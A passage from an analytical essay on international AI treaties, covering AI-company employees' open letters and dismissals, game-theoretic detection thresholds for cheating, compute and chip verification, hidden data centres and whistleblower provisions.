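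Employees' own statements are better evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Signing was not very risky with so many others doing the same, and the letter asked for government action rather than a sacrifice by the signatories' own employers. VandeHei and Allen report that in November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

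Counting resignations is a poor way to measure how many AI company employees have strong convictions about the technology's dangers, even though resigning is harder than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Both may have strong convictions, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, presumably because they disagreed about whether someone who sees the danger should work on the problem from inside.

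In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few other details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

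The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

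Both accounts could be partly true. The three researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule because they thought safety required it, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule for reasons unrelated to safety. If the researchers knew they were risking their jobs, their conduct is strong evidence that they believed in what they were doing. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, which had hired them to do this work and had also invited METR in. To judge the company's motives, an outsider would need to know whether it had dismissed people for similar breaches that didn't involve safety, and whether the remaining staff still gave METR candid answers.

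## Does an AI treaty need parties who believe in it?

Rationalists argue that an AI treaty doesn't need parties who believe in it, provided that its drafters make compliance serve each party's interests. The drafters should assume that every party will cheat when cheating is worthwhile, and design the treaty so that it isn't. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) likewise argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments, just as nuclear disarmament would.

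In the fishing-boat dilemma, each navy always learned of an attack in time, but a government that secretly trains a forbidden AI model may never get caught. The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the punishment.

### How likely must detection be?

Let g be what a state gains in one period by cheating on an AI treaty, and let c be the loss its leaders feel from doing something they think is wrong. Let p be the chance that the other parties discover the breach before the next period, and let δ be the discount factor. Suppose that discovery ends the treaty for good, so the state that cheated loses 1 in every later period, and that its leaders feel no guilt about racing once everyone else is racing too.

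A loss of 1 in every period from the next one onward is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. The cheat suffers it only with probability p, so it does better to keep the treaty when

g − c ≤ pδ/(1 − δ)

which is the same as

p ≥ (g − c)(1 − δ)/δ

The condition does not change if the state plans to keep cheating until it is caught, because it faces the same gamble in each period.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the end of the treaty is worth a loss of 9 today. The detection needed to deter cheating is then:

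| Gain from cheating | No inner cost | Inner cost of 0.5 | Inner cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% | None needed |
| 3 | 33% | 28% | None needed |
| 9 | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 12 | Cannot be deterred | Cannot be deterred | 89% |

Even poor monitoring is enough to deter cheating when the gain is small. If the gain is more than 9, a state without scruples will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. A mild scruple halves the chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a gain of 1, but barely changes it for a gain of 9, where only a very strong conviction would help.

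Arms control has often relied on modest odds of detection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers a state that has secretly put five nuclear warheads into orbit. If inspectors check one satellite in ten and recognise a warhead nine times out of ten, they have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to deter the state. In the model above, a 37 percent chance of detection would deter a violation if the gain from it were no more than about 3.3.

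### When winning ends the game

This calculation could fail for advanced AI, because a state that cheated might gain enough power to escape punishment. If its AI were decisively better than anyone else's, it might disable its rivals' weapons or outproduce them all. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

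Leaders may also give the future less weight if they expect the AI race to end soon. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance in each period that somebody will win the race and make the treaty irrelevant. Their discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Deterring a gain of 1 now takes a 59 percent chance of detection instead of 11 percent, and even certain detection would not deter a gain above about 1.7.

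Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the decisive advantage. They assign a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to either losing the race or a global catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating first is better than cooperating only for a state with at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. If winning is still worth 2 but the risk of catastrophe is one in three, the state needs about a 75 percent chance.

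The risk of catastrophe gives even selfish leaders a reason for restraint. A leader who thinks an uncontrolled race could kill everyone has less to gain from starting one, whether or not he feels bound by a treaty. This is a belief about what AI would do, and a government can hold it without having internalized any norm. An AI treaty may depend more on this belief than on any sense of obligation.

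The economist Li Gan adds the problem of time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's example, two countries pause their most advanced AI work, and one may secretly resume. The outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both comply. Secretly resuming is worth 3.2 to the cheating country if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own programme. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, cheating is worth no more on average than complying. That is enough to deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

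The pause becomes harder to police as it goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years. The country ahead has to monitor more closely to detect cheating in that time, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Gan makes clear that these payoffs are illustrative, but they allow a rough estimate of how much belief in the treaty could help. If a guilty conscience also lowered the payoff from cheating by 0.35 for the leaders of the country behind, the required chance of detection would fall from 32 to 16 percent, and the shortest workable warning time from 6.9 months to about 3.1. But the country ahead could safely relax its monitoring only if it knew about those scruples.

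Strong beliefs about AI's dangers can also weaken a treaty. Its deterrent depends on each country being willing to restart its programme if the other cheats, even though a race would be more dangerous for both. In Gan's example, restarting is worth it. But if a country valued its survival, apart from any strategic advantage, more than three times as highly as Gan assumes, it would do better to stay paused and let the other country win. A rival that knew this could cheat without fearing that response. A government deeply worried about AI would therefore need another punishment it was willing to use, such as sanctions.

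### What inspectors could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, fewer than some existing models needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

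Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, install cameras, and measure the chips' power use and the data passing between them. They could also rerun part of a declared job to check that it gives the declared result. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre could then account for its chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a large forbidden training run. Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, but most of the other methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around devices built into or attached to chips until engineers make substantial progress.

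Hidden sites are a harder problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state hides its data centres, nobody can rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers using public sources have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and intelligence agencies could presumably trace more.

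Research on better training methods leaves even less evidence to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, but no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight in the world.

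Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons coming from its warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable test to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens.

Even perfect inspection would show only what a state did, not why. Better monitoring would make compliance weaker evidence of motive, because a state that expects any violation to be detected will comply whatever it believes. Kelman could identify internalization in his experiment only because he sometimes removed the surveillance.

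### What belief could add

Belief in the treaty matters most where monitoring is weakest. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding a small secret laboratory, the threat of ending the treaty deters cheating only when the gain from it is at most 0.45. To deter cheating that would gain 1, the leaders' scruples about breaking the treaty would have to make up the other 0.55.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no standing inspection system. One reason, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, is that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Britain and the United States had given up their programmes before the treaty existed. Without inspection, the treaty worked for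 these two states, which no longer wanted the weapons, but failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which still did. The American decision to give up the weapons need not have been a moral one, however, since officials also doubted that they were useful.

Sincerity would also help governments deal with ambiguous evidence. Suppose monitors raise a false alarm in 2 percent of periods. A treaty that ended at the first alarm would have an 82 percent chance of surviving ten periods, even if nobody cheated. Governments that had good reason to trust each other could investigate an alarm before ending the treaty. Waiting would also help a government that was cheating, so it is safe only if the trust is justified.

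No treaty can list every dangerous method that researchers might invent. Scher and colleagues would therefore let a technical body keep a list of approved methods for large training runs and tighten limits in an emergency. But emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep them. If a Chinese or American laboratory found a way to train a dangerous model below the monitored threshold, its government could use the method and veto the rule against it. A government that shared the treaty's purpose would want to close the loophole. A self-interested government might too, if it expected its rival to find the same method soon.

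A treaty also has to survive changes of government. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran because a new president thought it was a bad deal, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins an AI treaty, builds up its chip industry with the other members' help, and then leaves. Their draft is therefore stricter about selling chip-making machines, which can produce chips for many years, than about selling the chips themselves. Today's leaders' belief in the treaty would not prevent such an exit unless their successors shared it.

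### Can enforcement drive out goodwill?

If belief is useful, heavy enforcement might do harm by weakening it. In an experiment reported by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who picked up their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the teachers and started treating it as a service they could buy.

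Studies of private contracts provide some evidence that outside coercion crowds out the parties' own efforts to make a deal work. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, the American law professors Scott and Stephan argue that the two can be similarly "rivalrous" in agreements between states, so the best design sometimes limits what courts and arbitrators can do. They don't oppose coercion in general, and think the right mix depends on the agreement.

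The detection formula shows when crowding out would matter. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a state gains 1 by cheating, its leaders' scruples are worth 0.6, and the chance of detection is 6 percent. The deterrent is 0.6 + 9 × 0.06, or 1.14, which exceeds the gain from cheating, so the state complies. If a harsher system raises the chance of detection to 9 percent but resentment cuts the scruples to 0.1, the deterrent falls to 0.91 and the state cheats. A 20 percent chance of detection would have deterred the state even if its leaders had no scruples.

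For an AI treaty, this is a better argument against an international court with automatic penalties than against inspectors. States enforce agreements themselves partly through retaliation and concern for reputation, and both work better when states know who has cheated. It is also unclear how far a finding about parents applies to governments that already expect their rivals to spy on them. The agreements Downs studied suggest that states seeking deep cooperation usually want more enforcement, though those states could be mistaken about what they need.

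Aarne and Petrie consider a stronger form of enforcement, in which AI chips would block forbidden work. This would prevent most violations, so goodwill would matter little. But a state that found a flaw in its chips could get ahead while its rivals were still restricted, which could make cheating more rewarding for that state.

### Provisions that might reveal commitment

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body. The United States did not join them, according to Hallas (2026) in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. Most of the countries that joined have few leading developers to test, so the call is weak evidence of what they would give up. A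 treaty could require more than a declaration. If its terms were harder to accept for a state that planned to cheat than for one that planned to comply, accepting them would be evidence that a state planned to comply.

Domestic legislation is an obvious requirement, and the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each member to prohibit and prevent banned research within its borders. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But an insincere government could pass the law and exempt its security services, or never prosecute their employees. The Soviet constitution of 1936, for example, guaranteed freedom of speech, but the government still punished its critics. A statute is better evidence of a government's intentions where independent judges can apply it to the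 government itself.

Access for inspectors is harder to fake, although a cheating state can open every declared site and leave a secret one undeclared. A right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice would address this if states used it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Other states would learn more from a state's refusal to admit inspectors than from its consent, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a presumed violation.

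Leaders could also publicly order their officials to report secret AI projects, even ones that a superior had authorised. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and their replies filled almost 700 pages. An insincere leader could give the same order and privately tell a trusted unit to ignore it, but this would be risky because anyone in the unit who had doubts could cite the public order. It would be easier to have staff sign statements that no banned work is under way, but Scher thinks these would be useless against a competent cheat.

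Whistleblower protection may be the most revealing provision. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 39 percent. If rewards, anonymity and a promise of asylum for their families raise each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to more than 99 percent. A government with no secret project loses little by accepting these protections, while one that has a project, or wants to keep the option, has a strong reason to resist them. Such a government might instead accept the protections on paper, then run the reporting hotline itself and punish callers, so employees would need a way to report to someone outside the country.

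A government that kept the treaty purely out of self-interest could accept all of these provisions as readily as one that believed in it. The provisions help identify states that intend to cheat, which is what the other parties most need to know, but they can't show which of the remaining states believe in the treaty.

Whistleblowing can also work when individuals believe in a norm that their government does not. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the programme. The Soviet government had plainly not internalized the ban on these weapons, but it relied on thousands of people to keep the programme secret, and one of them was enough to expose it. A secret AI project could be harder to expose. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty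 takes effect, so a government might need only a handful of loyal people to run one.
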